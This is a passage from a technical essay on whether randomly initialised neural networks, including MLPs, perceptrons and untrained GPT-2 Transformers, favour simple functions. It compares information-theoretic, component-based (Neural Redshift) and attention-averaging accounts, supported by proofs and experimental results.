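But the first condition concerns large outputs, and most of the direct tests use small ones. The truth table of a function of seven bits has only 128 bits, which is shorter than any realistic description of a network. The terms $K(g)$ and $K(n)$ could therefore raise the upper bound so high that it excludes nothing. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the rigorous result holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions. They also acknowledge that theory does not fully explain why the computable version works so well on small systems.

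### Why an upper bound does not show a bias

A map with no bias can satisfy the upper bound. For example, a map that keeps only the first $m$ bits of its input gives every output probability $2^{-m}$. This is close to the bound for complex outputs and far below it for simple ones.

This map is linear, so the fourth condition excludes it. But one can read the $m$ bits as a number $x$ and output the last $m$ bits of $2x^2+x$ instead. That rule is simple and non-linear, and it never sends two numbers to the same output, so all outputs remain equally likely. The five conditions therefore allow a simplicity bias but do not guarantee one. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows only what form a bias would take if there is one. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024), researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias.

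The bound also allows some simple outputs to be very improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* attributes such outputs to unusually simple inputs. Because there are few simple inputs, outputs far below the bound can account for only a limited share of the total probability.

The case for neural networks therefore needs evidence that the bias exists. In the seven-bit experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues, the network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each. When they ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank $r$ has a probability proportional to $1/r$:

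$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}.$$

This formula has no adjustable constants and gives the most frequent function a probability of about 1.1%, compared with about $3\times10^{-39}$ if all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely. The frequent functions all had low LZ complexity, and changing the weight distribution had little effect on the curve. But even ten billion draws test the formula over only about ten of the 39 orders of magnitude it spans, so the rest is extrapolation.

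### The perceptron theorem

Mingard and colleagues proved that a bias exists in a much simpler network, the perceptron, which is the threshold unit from the earlier two-input example extended to $n$ inputs. Their theorem assumes that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weights' distribution unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian centred on zero. If $T$ is the number of inputs that receive output 1, then for $n$ input bits

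$$P(T=t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n-1.$$

The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their sizes $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and then their signs. All $2^n$ sign patterns are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each pattern gives a different value of $T$. One way to see this is to let $N$ be the set of positions with negative weights and to swap 0 and 1 in those positions, which only relabels the inputs. If $y$ is the relabelled input, the unit outputs 1 exactly when

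$$\sum_i a_i y_i > \sum_{i \in N} a_i.$$

The left side takes the sum of every subset of the sizes, and the right side is the sum of one subset, $N$. $T$ is therefore the number of subsets whose sum is larger than that of $N$. With continuous weights, no two subsets have the same sum, so the $2^n$ choices of $N$ give each value of $T$ from $0$ to $2^n-1$ exactly once.

When $T$ is uniformly distributed, the probabilities of individual functions are very uneven, because few functions have very few or very many ones. If the perceptron can express $|F_t|$ functions with $t$ ones, their average probability is $2^{-n}/|F_t|$. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128. Seven functions have a single 1, so each has probability 1/896 on average. At intermediate values of $t$, many more functions share the same total probability of 1/128.

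Functions with few ones, or few zeros, also have short formulas, so Mingard and colleagues can turn this result into one about complexity. They prove that the function computed at random initialisation has a formula with fewer than $k$ logical connectives with probability greater than $k/(n2^n)$. For seven inputs and $k=32$, this lower bound is 3.6%. For a function picked uniformly from all $2^{128}$, their approximation puts the probability at about $10^{-29}$.

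The theorem concerns only the balance between zeros and ones, but simulations also showed a bias that balance alone does not explain. The most probable functions with 64 ones out of 128 were more probable than the most probable functions with 47 ones, although they are more balanced. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to very simple balanced functions, such as the one whose table alternates between 0 and 1. Bias among functions with the same number of ones was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian weights.

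A perceptron cannot compute XOR, so its bias would matter little if extra layers removed it. Mingard and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards unbalanced outputs. The proof covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but not attention.

### Deep networks and the distance to a different answer

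De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a bias towards functions with low sensitivity to changes in the input. They studied wide, fully connected ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, which classify strings of $n$ bits by the sign of a single output $\phi(x)$. They asked how many bits of a given string one must flip to change its classification.

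In the infinite-width limit the outputs for different strings follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Their correlation depends only on the fraction of bits that the strings share. If $Q$ is the variance of the output, flipping one bit changes it by a random amount with variance of about

$$\frac{4Q\,F'(1)}{n},$$

where $F'(1)$ measures how quickly the correlation falls as two identical strings begin to differ. For ReLU it is at most 1. A typical output has size $\sqrt Q$. If the changes from successive flips are independent, their variances add up, so it takes about $n/4$ random flips or more to change the sign.

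This is a heuristic estimate, but De Palma and colleagues also proved that the average number of random flips grows in proportion to $n$. In their simulations, which used two hidden layers, it was about $n/3$. Someone who can choose the most damaging bits needs far fewer flips, but still at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

on average. For 1,000 bits, that comes to roughly 5 chosen flips or 333 random ones. A function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions typically changes its output after one chosen flip or two random ones, however long the string is.

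PARITY has a very short program, so the information-theoretic bound allows it to be common. But flipping any single input bit changes its output, and De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability is exponentially small in $n$. Random networks of this kind favour functions that are stable under small changes to the input, so they do not favour every function that is simple by Kolmogorov's definition.

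### Untrained GPT-2

Neither theorem applies directly to a Transformer that generates text. Goldblum and colleagues tested that case with untrained GPT-2 Base, Medium and Large models. In the first experiment, the models generated sequences of ten tokens, with two arbitrary tokens standing for 0 and 1. The researchers defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest unit that produces it by repetition. A sequence of ten zeros has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 52 of the 1,024 possible sequences have complexity 5 or lower.

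Goldblum and colleagues generated one million sequences, each from a fresh initialisation, so that every string could appear many times. The average probability of a string fell exponentially with its complexity. They also used these probabilities to predict the next token, and the predictions were accurate for simple sequences. Accuracy over all 1,024 strings must average exactly one half, so above-half accuracy on simple strings is offset by below-half accuracy on complex ones.

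A very weak mechanism could produce part of this preference. Suppose each initialisation gives one of the two tokens a probability of 0.6 at every step, regardless of the earlier tokens, and the favoured token varies between initialisations. Ten zeros then have an overall probability of

$$\tfrac12\left(0.6^{10}+0.4^{10}\right) \approx 0.0031,$$

which is about three times the probability under fair coin tosses. The alternating string 0101010101 becomes slightly less likely than under fair tosses. A surplus of constant strings may therefore reflect nothing more than uneven preferences among tokens, but a surplus of alternating strings would need the model to respond to the context.

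For the second experiment, the comparison of 100-token sequences mentioned earlier, Goldblum and colleagues ran a one-tailed t-test with 100,000 sequences from each source. The null hypothesis was that the GPT-2 sequences were on average at least as complex as uniformly random ones, whose mean complexity was 98.36.

| Mean complexity | Base | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 98.00 | 97.99 | 98.00 |
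| Trained GPT-2 | 60.81 | 48.41 | 46.34 |

The test rejected the null hypothesis for all six models. The t-statistics for the untrained models were around −40, but the samples were so large that this corresponds to a difference of only about 0.18 standard deviations. Training lowered the mean complexity of the Base model about a hundred times as much as random initialisation did.

A complexity of 98 means that the repeating unit is 98 tokens long, so only the last two tokens of the sequence repeat the first two. Even uniformly random strings score slightly below 100, because their last symbols sometimes match their first ones by chance. So the untrained models hardly repeated themselves in this experiment. The measure may understate their regularity, though, because a single token can greatly raise the complexity of an otherwise repetitive sequence. For example, 99 zeros followed by a 1 have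 complexity 100. Together, the ten-token and 100-token results support a weak preference for repetition before training and a much stronger one after it.

Before training, a model's size did not affect how simple its sequences were, but after training, larger models produced simpler ones. The result before training fits the view of Valle Pérez and colleagues, who expect a function's probability to depend little on the number of weights once a network is expressive enough. The result after training suggests that most of the preference for simplicity in trained models comes from the training text or the training process.

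### Networks that lose the bias

Changing the scale of the weights can remove the simplicity bias in some networks, which suggests that the bias is not a property of neural networks in general. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, ten layers and the activation function tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The simplicity bias weakened as they increased the weight scale $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8. Large weights push such a network into what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer.

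The preprint of the same paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), derives what happens in the extreme case. As the width, the depth and $\sigma_w$ all go to infinity, the correlation between the outputs for any two different inputs goes to zero. The outputs are jointly Gaussian, so zero correlation makes them independent, and each one is equally likely to be positive or negative. On $m$ inputs every function then has the same probability:

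$$P(f) = 2^{-m}.$$

Finite networks do not reach this limit. The measurements at $\sigma_w=8$ show that a network can make each simple function far more likely than each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only $3\times10^{-39}$, and the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions were numerous enough to make up nearly all random draws.

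At $\sigma_w=1$, the probability of a function fell with its complexity $K$ roughly as $2^{-K}$. This cancels the growth in the number of functions as $K$ increases, so the distribution over complexity levels was nearly flat. A random draw from even this strongly biased network was about as likely to be complex as simple, whereas a uniform choice among all functions would almost always give a complexity close to the maximum.

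Defenders of the general view can reply that with ReLU the bias barely changed with $\sigma_w$, and that, according to the preprint, people do not typically train networks with the activations and weight scales that remove it. But this makes the claim depend on the activation function and the initialisation, so the general argument alone cannot settle what happens in a Transformer with GELU and attention. Defenders can also reply that the chaotic regime does not contradict the information-theoretic bound, because a uniform prior satisfies it. That is correct, but a bound that holds with or without the bias cannot be the reason for the bias.

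De Palma and colleagues had already found a related problem with tanh. For some weight scales, $F'(1)$ grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the distance to a differently classified string can shrink exponentially. Their theorem still holds because it fixes the depth and lets the strings grow longer. The derivation of the uniform prior instead fixes the set of inputs and lets the depth grow. We can't determine from either limit alone how much bias remains in a real network with finite depth and finite inputs.

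### Simple in which language?

A more philosophical objection is that every prior favours simple functions in some description language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that probabilities correspond to description lengths. Given any prior $P$, one can design a code that describes each function $f$ in about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, which makes the probable functions simple by construction. Under a uniform prior over Boolean functions of seven bits, every function gets a 128-bit description. Saying that a network has a simplicity bias is therefore uninformative unless one specifies the language used to measure simplicity.

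Kolmogorov complexity does not fully avoid this problem. Changing the computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the two computers. Sterkenburg notes that, for any one function, a suitable choice of computers can make the difference as large as one likes.

His main target is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with short programs. As a recent example of its use in neural network research, he cites Mingard, Rees and colleagues, who suggest exploring links between the method and their findings. The method eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, and some researchers treat it as a theoretical justification for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Sterkenburg argues that this guarantee comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight,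 and that favouring short programs adds nothing to it. The method is also uncomputable, and any computable approximation loses the guarantee. A neural network is computable, so Solomonoff induction cannot justify its prior. The prior needs a justification based on the data to which people apply the network.

One reply is that the choice of language is partly constrained. Suppose a network flips its output wherever a fixed random function $r$ outputs 1. This network favours $r and similar functions, which are simple only in a language that has $r$ as a basic symbol. The information-theoretic argument excludes such a network because writing down $r$ takes about $2^n$ bits, so the map is not simple. Real architectures have short descriptions in ordinary programming languages, so the relevant languages are those in which short code stays short. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found the same pattern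 with several complexity measures, but these measures overlap, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

The two sides are closer on the need for justification than the dispute suggests. The 2023 preprint concedes that without any knowledge of the data, no inductive bias is better than another, so an argument for Occam's razor must start from some such knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence about real data. The compression program bzip2 reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. Real text is therefore far from random in a way that an ordinary compressor can detect. Sterkenburg also accepts that a match between a network's prior and real data may be significant, but he regards it as a starting point for asking which kinds of data the prior suits.

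## View two: each component shifts complexity, and Transformers inherit the result

Teney and colleagues argue that every architecture is biased towards some level of complexity, not necessarily a low one, and that its components set that level. A tanh network that loses its bias towards simple functions as its weights grow is normal on this view, but an exception to explain away on the general view. In their account, common networks favour simple functions because researchers have settled on components such as ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections, and other components would produce networks that favour complicated functions.

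In their formal statement, every architecture and every distribution of weights has a preferred complexity $c$ such that a random draw $\theta$ satisfies

$$C(f_\theta) = c \quad \text{with very high probability,}$$

where $C$ is a complexity measure. The name Neural Redshift refers to physical effects that shift a signal towards lower frequencies. The theory also says that $c$ influences what a network learns in training, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.

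### How they measured random networks

The basic experiment uses an MLP with two inputs and one output. Teney and colleagues draw each bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and each weight uniformly between $-s$ and $s$, where

$$s = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are a layer's numbers of input and output units. With $\alpha=1$ this is a common initialisation scheme, and between two layers of 256 units it gives $s \approx 0.11$. The multiplier $\alpha$ makes the weights larger, and goes up to 10 for ReLU and similar functions, 20 for sine, 30 for the Gaussian and 50 for tanh, in networks with one to six layers. Many of these settings are far outside normal initialisation. Teney and colleagues justify them on the grounds that large activations, which occur in trained models, would have the same effects as large weights.

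They evaluate each network on the 64 × 64 grid described earlier, which gives a greyscale picture of the function. They then compute the function's Fourier, polynomial and LZ complexity. They report similar findings for Gaussian, long-tailed and other weight distributions, but the appendix they cite for this comparison contains experiments on trained networks, so they have published no data to support the claim.

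### ReLU and the scale of the weights

Random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale in the experiment. Their complexity scores showed essentially zero variation between draws, but the scoring scale extends to functions that look like white noise, so moderate differences between simple functions would barely register. ReLU networks can also express complex functions, but this requires precisely adjusted weights, which random draws are very unlikely to produce.

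ReLU is insensitive to weight scale because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Take a network with $L$ layers of weights, multiply all the weights by $\alpha$ and leave the biases alone. Pulling the factors of $\alpha$ out of each layer in turn gives

$$f(x;\, \alpha W,\, b_1, \dots, b_L) = \alpha^L f\!\left(x;\, W,\, \frac{b_1}{\alpha}, \frac{b_2}{\alpha^2}, \dots, \frac{b_L}{\alpha^L}\right).$$

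The factor $\alpha^L$ only scales the output, which doesn't change any of the three measures. Larger weights are therefore equivalent to smaller biases. As $\alpha$ grows, the biases have less effect and the function approaches that of a network without biases, which is linear along every ray from the origin, so complexity cannot keep rising. This also connects two findings from Teney and colleagues, that weight size hardly matters for ReLU and that bias size has no impact.

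### GELU and similar functions

GELU, Swish and SELU also gave simple functions, but these functions became slightly more complex as depth and weight scale increased. Swish multiplies its input by the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SELU is linear for positive inputs and levels off towards a fixed negative value as inputs become more negative.

For GELU, the reason for the slight rise is visible in the formula. With $\Phi(x)$ for the normal probability by which GELU multiplies its input,

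$$\frac{\mathrm{GELU}(\alpha x)}{\alpha} = x\,\Phi(\alpha x).$$

For small $\alpha$ this is close to the straight line $x/2$, and for large $\alpha$ it is close to ReLU. Larger weights therefore bend the function more sharply, but only until it has the shape of a ReLU.

### Tanh, Gaussian and sine

The other activation functions have no such limit. A tanh neuron is nearly linear for small inputs, but approaches a step function as its weights grow. Larger weights also make the Gaussian activation, $e^{-x^2/2}$, a narrower bump, and multiplying the input of a sine by ten multiplies its frequency by ten. Teney and colleagues found that greater depth and larger weights greatly increased the complexity of all three.

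Their evidence is purely empirical, but there is a theory for very wide MLPs that covers much of the same ground. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks in the infinite-width limit, with inputs on a sphere and every layer scaled to unit variance. They proved that the effect of depth depends on a single number. Without biases, it is

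$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(Z)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]},$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, $\phi'$ its slope and $Z$ a standard normal variable. Each extra layer multiplies the average squared slope of the network's function by $r$. If $r$ is below 1, a deep network computes something close to a constant. If $r$ is above 1, its function becomes rougher exponentially fast.

Replacing $\phi(z)$ with $\phi(az)$ and recalculating $r$ shows the effect of larger weights. The table gives $r$ for $a=1$ and $a=3$. It also gives the average output for standard normal inputs, which becomes relevant for GPT-2.

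| Activation | $r$ at scale 1 | $r$ at scale 3 | Average output at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| GELU | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| SELU | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Tanh | 1.18 | 2.10 | 0 |
| Sine | 1.31 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.33 | 4.26 | 0.71 |

At scale 3, six layers multiply the squared slope by about 87 for tanh and about half a million for sine, but leave it unchanged for ReLU. The Gaussian flattens functions at small scales and roughens them once $a$ exceeds about 1.55. Di Lillo and colleagues list GELU among the functions that flatten, but the formula gives it a multiplier slightly above 1 at every scale, which agrees better with the slight increase that Teney and colleagues measured.

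The theory also predicts steep places in deep ReLU networks that an average frequency would miss. In simulated ReLU networks with 80 layers, at least 99% of the variance lay in the two lowest frequencies on the sphere. For tanh, even half of the variance required frequencies up to 399. But the average squared slope of a ReLU network stays constant with depth, so a nearly flat function must be steep somewhere. Di Lillo and colleagues attribute this to isolated spikes, which get narrower as layers are added. A coarse grid would mostly miss these spikes and make the network look simpler than it is.

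Because the activation function strongly affects complexity, it can be used to control a network's bias. A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), used meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another, to search for activation functions whose bias improves generalisation.

### Width

Width made no difference to complexity, even though wider networks can express more functions. Teney and colleagues explain that the contributions of the neurons in a layer average out to something that does not depend on how many neurons there are.

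This explanation relies on the initialisation. A neuron in the next layer adds up $n$ contributions, and the formula for $s$ makes the variance of each one proportional to $1/n$, so the variance of the sum does not depend on $n$. If the weights kept a fixed range, the typical size of the sum would grow as $\sqrt n$. Widening the network would then act like increasing the weight multiplier, and a wide tanh network would compute a more complex function than a narrow one.

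### Layer normalisation

In these MLPs, layer normalisation sits between the weights and the activation function:

$$x \leftarrow \phi\!\left(\frac{z - \bar z}{\mathrm{std}(z)}\right), \qquad z = Wx + b.$$

Multiplying $W$ and $b$ by the same number changes nothing, because the division in layer normalisation cancels it. In the experiment, layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. The scale $\gamma$, which a network normally applies after the division, then has the effect that weight size had. In a tanh network, this one number per layer can raise or lower the preferred complexity.

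Teney and colleagues list layer normalisation among the components that lower complexity. It does so in networks with large weights, but it can raise complexity when the weights are small. Li and colleagues measured the inputs to the GELU functions in a small GPT-2-style network at initialisation, and found a standard deviation of about 0.55 with layer normalisation and about 0.011 without it. GELU is practically a straight line for inputs as small as the latter, so layer normalisation makes this network less linear.

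GPT-2 also normalises before the first weight matrix of the MLP layer instead of after it, so doubling that matrix doubles the input to GELU. The MLP result therefore does not carry over exactly to GPT-2.

*Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) found that the placement of normalisation also affects how untrained ReLU classifiers divide inputs among classes. The networks often assigned most inputs to one class when normalisation came before the activation function, as in Neural Redshift, but split them about evenly when it came after. A classifier that gives almost every input the same label has low entropy, so moving the normalisation can change how simple a random network is by that measure.

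### Residual connections

Residual connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels in the experiment, for all activation functions and at any depth. Teney and colleagues explain that these connections bypass the stack of non-linear functions that makes deeper networks more complex.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that $r=2$, so that each layer in an ordinary stack doubles the squared slope. Twelve layers then multiply it by 4,096. Now give each layer a residual connection, let it normalise its input, and let its output have the same variance as the network's original input. When layer $l$ adds its output, the running sum already contains $l$ parts of equal variance, so the new layer makes up only a fraction $1/(l+1)$ of the total. Relative to the variance of the sum, the squared slope grows by

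$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{l+2}{l+1} = \frac{L+2}{2}.$$

For twelve layers this is 7. Depth still raises complexity, but in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially.

### Multiplicative gating

Gating multiplies the output of each neuron by a second number between 0 and 1, which the network also computes from the input:

$$x \leftarrow \phi(Wx+b) \odot \sigma(W'x+b').$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Gating clearly increased complexity, even in ReLU networks, and the effect grew with depth and weight magnitude.

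Multiplication creates high frequencies because the product of two waves contains a wave at the sum of their frequencies:

$$\sin(px)\sin(qx) = \tfrac12\cos\big((p-q)x\big) - \tfrac12\cos\big((p+q)x\big).$$

If every layer multiplies two signals that both contain the highest frequency so far, that frequency can double with each layer. Gating also removes ReLU's protection against large weights. The gate gets steeper as the weights grow, so $\alpha$ no longer factors out of the layer.

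Teney and colleagues count attention as a multiplicative interaction because it multiplies the value vectors by attention weights that also depend on the input. They therefore expect attention to raise complexity, although other researchers expect its averaging to lower it.

### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues built a network that avoids all these biases by treating every frequency alike. It has a single layer of sine neurons, one for each wave in the Fourier decomposition. The input weights are fixed, and the adjustable parameters are the size and phase of each wave. With random parameters, the spectrum is flat.

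A flat spectrum is biased towards complexity, though, and random draws from this network look like white noise. In two dimensions, most waves have high frequencies because there are more ways to combine two large numbers than two small ones. On a 64 × 64 grid, where each input direction has frequencies up to 32, the average frequency over all waves is about 24 and the maximum is about 45.

In a test where networks learned to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels, gradient descent trained this network to reproduce those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random. This happened because the network's prior is the continuous version of giving equal odds to all output tables. All waves are equally strong and have independent random phases, so the values at different grid points are uncorrelated, and the known pixels carry almost no information about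 the missing ones.

The network with no preferred frequency also helps explain an earlier result by Chiang and colleagues, who found that randomly drawn weights tend to generalise well as long as they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues replicated this with a different loss function (the formula that scores errors in training), but not when they replaced the ordinary MLP with this network. To generalise well, random weights must therefore fit the training data and also come from a prior that suits the task.

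### Changing the parts of an untrained GPT-2

Teney and colleagues tested whether the same components have the same effects in a language model. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens by greedy decoding, each from a GPT-2 with weights newly drawn from its default distribution, and averaged the sequences' LZ complexity. The standard model has GELU activations, a layer-normalisation scale of 1 and 12 Transformer blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer. They tried seven activation functions, 1 to 12 blocks at scale 1, and scales from 0 to 7 with 12 blocks.

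The standard model generated relatively simple sequences, consistent with the weak preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues had found in untrained GPT-2 models. Changing the activation function had a large effect. ReLU lowered complexity, while SELU, tanh and sine raised it. With the Gaussian, complexity started low but rose above that of most other functions as the layer-normalisation scale increased. A larger scale generally raised complexity, as larger activations did in the MLPs. Adding more blocks magnified the differences between activation functions and between scales.

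The curves for SELU, tanh and sine also had "shoulders" that Teney and colleagues could not explain. The researchers suggest that the shoulders are connected to these functions outputting negative values the most.

They conclude that Transformers inherit their bias from their building blocks, through mechanisms like those in MLPs. Much of the pattern matches. ReLU gives simpler output than tanh and sine in both settings, and the Gaussian climbs, as expected for a function whose $r$ rises from 0.33 to 4.26.

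SELU does not fit this pattern, because it favoured simplicity in the MLPs, as ReLU and GELU did, but raised complexity in GPT-2, as tanh and sine did. Its value of $r$ at scale 1 is the same as GELU's, so the growth of slopes cannot easily explain the difference. The average output might explain it, since SELU, tanh and sine all average zero for standard normal inputs, whereas ReLU, GELU and the Gaussian do not. Li and colleagues proved that in a simplified MLP, ReLU pulls the internal vectors for different inputs towards a common direction and tanh does not. In a language model, a common direction favours the same few tokens whatever the context, which would make the output repetitive. This would explain why changing GELU to SELU matters in GPT-2 but hardly matters in an MLP that computes a function on a grid. The average output also separates out the same three activation functions as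 the shoulders do, although it does not explain the shape of the curves.

If this is right, the components do affect the Transformer's output, but partly through a different mechanism from the one in the MLP experiments. Both mechanisms seem to operate with the Gaussian, since its average output stays well above zero at the scales where its sequences become complex.

### Attention, residual connections and greedy decoding

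The experiment varied the activation function, the number of blocks and the scale in layer normalisation, but did not remove attention or residual connections. Teney and colleagues are extrapolating from gating and residual connections in MLPs when they write that attention seems to push a Transformer towards higher complexity and residual connections towards lower complexity.

In GPT-2, residual connections also encourage repetition, an effect that can't be seen in the small MLPs. They carry the latest token's vector through to the output layer, which uses the same matrix as the embedding layer. This gives the latest token a slight advantage in the prediction of the next one, regardless of the activation function.

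It is also unclear whether the increase in complexity at larger layer-normalisation scales comes from the MLP layers, from attention or from both. If the scale changes in every block, it enlarges the queries and keys in attention as well as the inputs to the MLP layers. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so they grow with the square of the scale. With GPT-2's usual initial weights, which have a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 at scale 1 and about 15 at scale 7. Between these scales, attention goes from averaging almost evenly over the earlier tokens to concentrating on very few of them.

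Greedy decoding raises a further doubt because it always chooses the most probable token, even if that token is only slightly more probable than the others. A rough calculation from the initial weights gives the most probable token of an untrained GPT-2 a probability of about 0.02% at the standard settings, so sampling would seldom choose it even once in 100 steps.

Work on trained models confirms that the decoding rule can make a large difference. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) trained a 12-layer Transformer to find its way through a graph. Under greedy decoding, its accuracy was 15.0% and its average looping count was 16.89, where a perfect learner would score 1. Ordinary sampling from the model's probabilities raised accuracy to 79.8% and reduced looping. Loops can also sustain themselves, because the probability that a trained model repeats a passage increases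 with each repetition, according to earlier work cited in *Repetitions are not all alike*.

The appendix to Neural Redshift does not compare greedy decoding with sampling, so the doubt remains, although nobody has shown that it undermines the result. All versions of GPT-2 in the experiment used the same decoding rule, so greedy decoding alone cannot explain why tanh gives more complex sequences than ReLU. It could still exaggerate both this difference and the simplicity of the standard model's output.

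## View three: averaging in attention makes random Transformers insensitive to single inputs

On the third view, attention lowers a Transformer's complexity because it averages over the symbols of a sequence, whereas Teney and colleagues expect attention to raise it. In a long string, each symbol contributes only a small share of the average, so changing one symbol seldom changes the output. The resulting simplicity bias is a bias towards low sensitivity.

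### Random Transformers and random LSTMs

The claim goes back to 2022, when Bhattamishra and colleagues compared random Transformers with random LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each one. Transformers had largely replaced recurrent networks in language processing, although they were no better, and sometimes worse, at learning simple formal languages such as PARITY. The researchers suspected that Transformers had a stronger bias towards simple functions, which might help explain their success.

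For each architecture, size and initialisation, they drew between 75 and 1,000 models and estimated the normalised average sensitivity, mostly on 20-bit strings.

| How the weights were drawn | Result |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | Transformers far less sensitive than LSTMs |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 10 | Transformers far less sensitive than LSTMs |
| Xavier uniform | Both low, Transformers somewhat lower |
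| Xavier normal | Both low, Transformers somewhat lower |

Even the LSTMs with large weights were less sensitive than a typical random function. People use the Xavier schemes in practice, so the wide gap between the architectures appears only in networks that nobody would normally train. Xavier LSTMs probably score low because they lose information about early bits. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its state by a number between 0 and 1, which stays near one half when the weights are small. The effect of a bit then roughly halves with every later bit, so the early bits have little effect after 20 steps.

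With uniform weights, extra layers made sensitive functions more likely in both Transformers and recurrent networks, but 12-layer Transformers were still much more likely to compute low-sensitivity functions than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers became less sensitive as they got wider and as the strings got longer. The sensitivity of LSTMs changed little with width and stayed quite high even at 200 bits.

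Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for PARITY on five-bit strings. There are $2^{32}$ functions of five bits, or about 4.3 billion, so a uniform choice would almost never produce it. Among ten million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed PARITY, roughly 140,000 times the uniform rate. None of ten million random Transformers did. PARITY is therefore much rarer in random Transformers than in random LSTMs, but this result doesn't show that it is rarer than under a uniform choice, because ten million uniform choices would almost certainly have missed it too.

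### What equal averaging does to a function

A network with one attention layer is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that attention gives every position the same weight, that the output comes from the marker token at the end, and that the bits are written as $+1$ and $-1$. Equal averaging discards the order of the bits, so the output can depend only on their mean. With a linear output layer,

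$$T(x) = b + c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

The number $b$ includes everything that does not depend on the bits, including the contribution of the marker's own vector, which the residual connection carries through. The sign of $T(x)$ gives the classification, and flipping one bit changes $T(x)$ by $2|c|/N$.

If $b$ is larger in magnitude than $c$, the sign never changes and the function is constant. Otherwise the output depends on whether the number of ones exceeds a threshold. For 20 bits, a threshold between 14 and 15 ones gives a normalised average sensitivity of 0.022. Thresholds near the middle give the highest sensitivity, 0.18, which is still far below the 0.5 of a typical random function.

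De Palma and colleagues proved that wide fully connected networks are also insensitive to single flips. In their networks, one flip changes the output by at most about $2/\sqrt{N}$ of its typical size. In the averaging network, the output varies between random strings by about $|c|/\sqrt N$, so a single flip again amounts to $2/\sqrt N$ of the variation. But this variation shrinks as strings get longer, while $b$ does not, so for long strings $b$ determines the output almost everywhere. Averaging thus pushes random networks towards functions that are constant or nearly so, which is a stronger effect than ordinary insensitivity.

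### Large weights select instead of averaging

In the networks with the largest gap, attention is far from averaging its inputs equally. If the entries of those inputs are about size 1, and the layer has $d$ units and weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2 d$. Under Xavier normal initialisation this is 1, so attention still spreads over many positions. For $d=256$ and $\sigma=10$ it is 25,600, and because the softmax exponentiates differences between scores, almost all the weight goes to the position with the highest score.

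This agrees with what Bhattamishra and colleagues saw in the attention weights of their random Transformers. The networks behaved much like ones with hard attention, in which each head attends to a single position. The researchers say the cause of the low sensitivity is not entirely clear, but they suggest a connection to circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, which can simulate hard-attention Transformers and have low average sensitivity.

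A direct count gives the same answer for one layer. The weights fix two possible scores at each position, one for a 0 and one for a 1, and a random string selects one of the two. The marker's head copies information from the position with the highest selected score. A flip can matter only if it deselects that score or selects a higher one. Only one flip deselects it. If we go down the list of all possible scores from the top, each score we reach is selected with probability at least 1/2, so on average at most one unselected score lies above the highest selected one. On average, therefore, at most two of the $N$ flips matter with one head, and at most $2H$ with $H$ heads, however long the string is.

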